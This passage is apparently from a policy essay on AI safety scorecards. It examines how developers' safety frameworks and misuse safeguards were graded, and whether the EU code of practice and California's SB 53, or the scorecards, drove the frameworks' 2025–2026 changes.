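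The argument for considering competitors is reasonable, and it is strongest for misuse because an attacker can choose the least protected model. If one company holds back a model while a rival offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, the attacker loses little. The reviewers replied that every company can reason this way, which leads to a race to the bottom.

The argument is also weak in practice, because a company using it has to know how well its rivals' safeguards work, and the 2025 disclosures did not give outsiders enough information to tell. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This makes the exception harder to abuse, but the company would still lack the information it needs to make the comparison.

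#### A better grade after a weaker promise

Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose to a B-, the highest any of the four developers had received in that category since the start of 2025. But one reviewer in the same edition wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Both judgments can be fair. Anthropic's documents had become more detailed, and the reviewers credited its risk tiers, threat modelling and provision for outside reviews. The grade is also an average, so a very critical reviewer may have had little effect on it. But if the Index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies, this result was a confusing signal, because Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise and got a better grade.

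#### The findings on misuse safeguards

The reviewers' findings on misuse were similar to those from December. Companies rarely set quantitative thresholds, so it was unclear what evidence would make them strengthen their safeguards. No company had run a human trial on its flagship model in the Index, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. The reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding."

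OpenAI overtook Anthropic for first place in Risk Assessment, partly because of its range of outside testers. This fits its survey answers, which describe the most thorough outside testing of safeguards. The result shows that outsiders had good opportunities to find flaws in OpenAI's safeguards, but not that those safeguards were the strongest.

### Was it the law or the scorecards?

Two sets of rules arrived at about the same time as the 2025 grades. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to meeting obligations under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Both cover much of what the graders asked for, so a company that improved its framework in 2026 may have done so because of the law rather than its grades.

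Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, from early 2026, is the clearest case. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, the same figures SB 53 uses. Anthropic calls these statutory thresholds and says its main framework addresses more extreme risks. The compliance framework also covers hacking, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks the EU code tells companies always to consider.

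OpenAI's framework, which predates SB 53, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's figures are lower, which suggests that they came from the law rather than from a general trend among developers.

The EU code may also be why Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers only to "post-market monitoring", a phrase the code uses. If the company took the phrase from the code, the law made its framework less specific about misuse.

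The spread of frameworks is also weak evidence that the scorecards influenced developers. The International AI Safety Report found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. But the Index graded only five of the twelve companies that METR lists, and the other seven, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published frameworks without a grade from the Index.

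In December 2025, the Index had also recommended that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud publish frameworks, but none had by June 2026. Mistral had no public framework either, despite facing legal pressure as a company based in the EU.

In December 2025, Tegmark gave a different example of the Index's influence, crediting companies with some improvements over time, such as Google's openness about its whistleblower policy (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). Google DeepMind shared details through the survey, so the Index probably did prompt that disclosure. Anthropic, which had promised in 2025 to publish its own policy, had done so by mid-2026. But SB 53 also requires whistleblower protection and a channel for anonymous reports. Neither company's change affects whether someone can misuse a model.

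Neither the law nor the scorecards had led developers to set measurable thresholds for misuse safeguards by June 2026. The EU code asks for measurable levels of risk, but SB 53 only requires a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards, which it can do without numbers. The lack of change after both kinds of pressure suggests that developers either don't know how to set measurable thresholds or don't want outsiders to hold them to any.

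Governments can also put far more pressure on developers than scorecards, whose low grades have never taken a model off the market. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, according to the Institute.

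However, the law and the scorecards share some people and ideas, so their influences are not entirely separate. Jessica Newman, who graded companies for the December 2025 edition, had also taken part in the discussions on the EU code. For the 2026 edition, the Institute gave its reviewers summaries of SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as a reference.

SB 53 may also make the trackers more useful. When Stein-Perlman found xAI violating its own framework in 2025, the company risked little beyond embarrassment. Now that the law is in force, a similar discovery could lead to a fine. The maximum fine is small for a leading developer, but the law gives outsiders who find violations someone besides the press to report them to.
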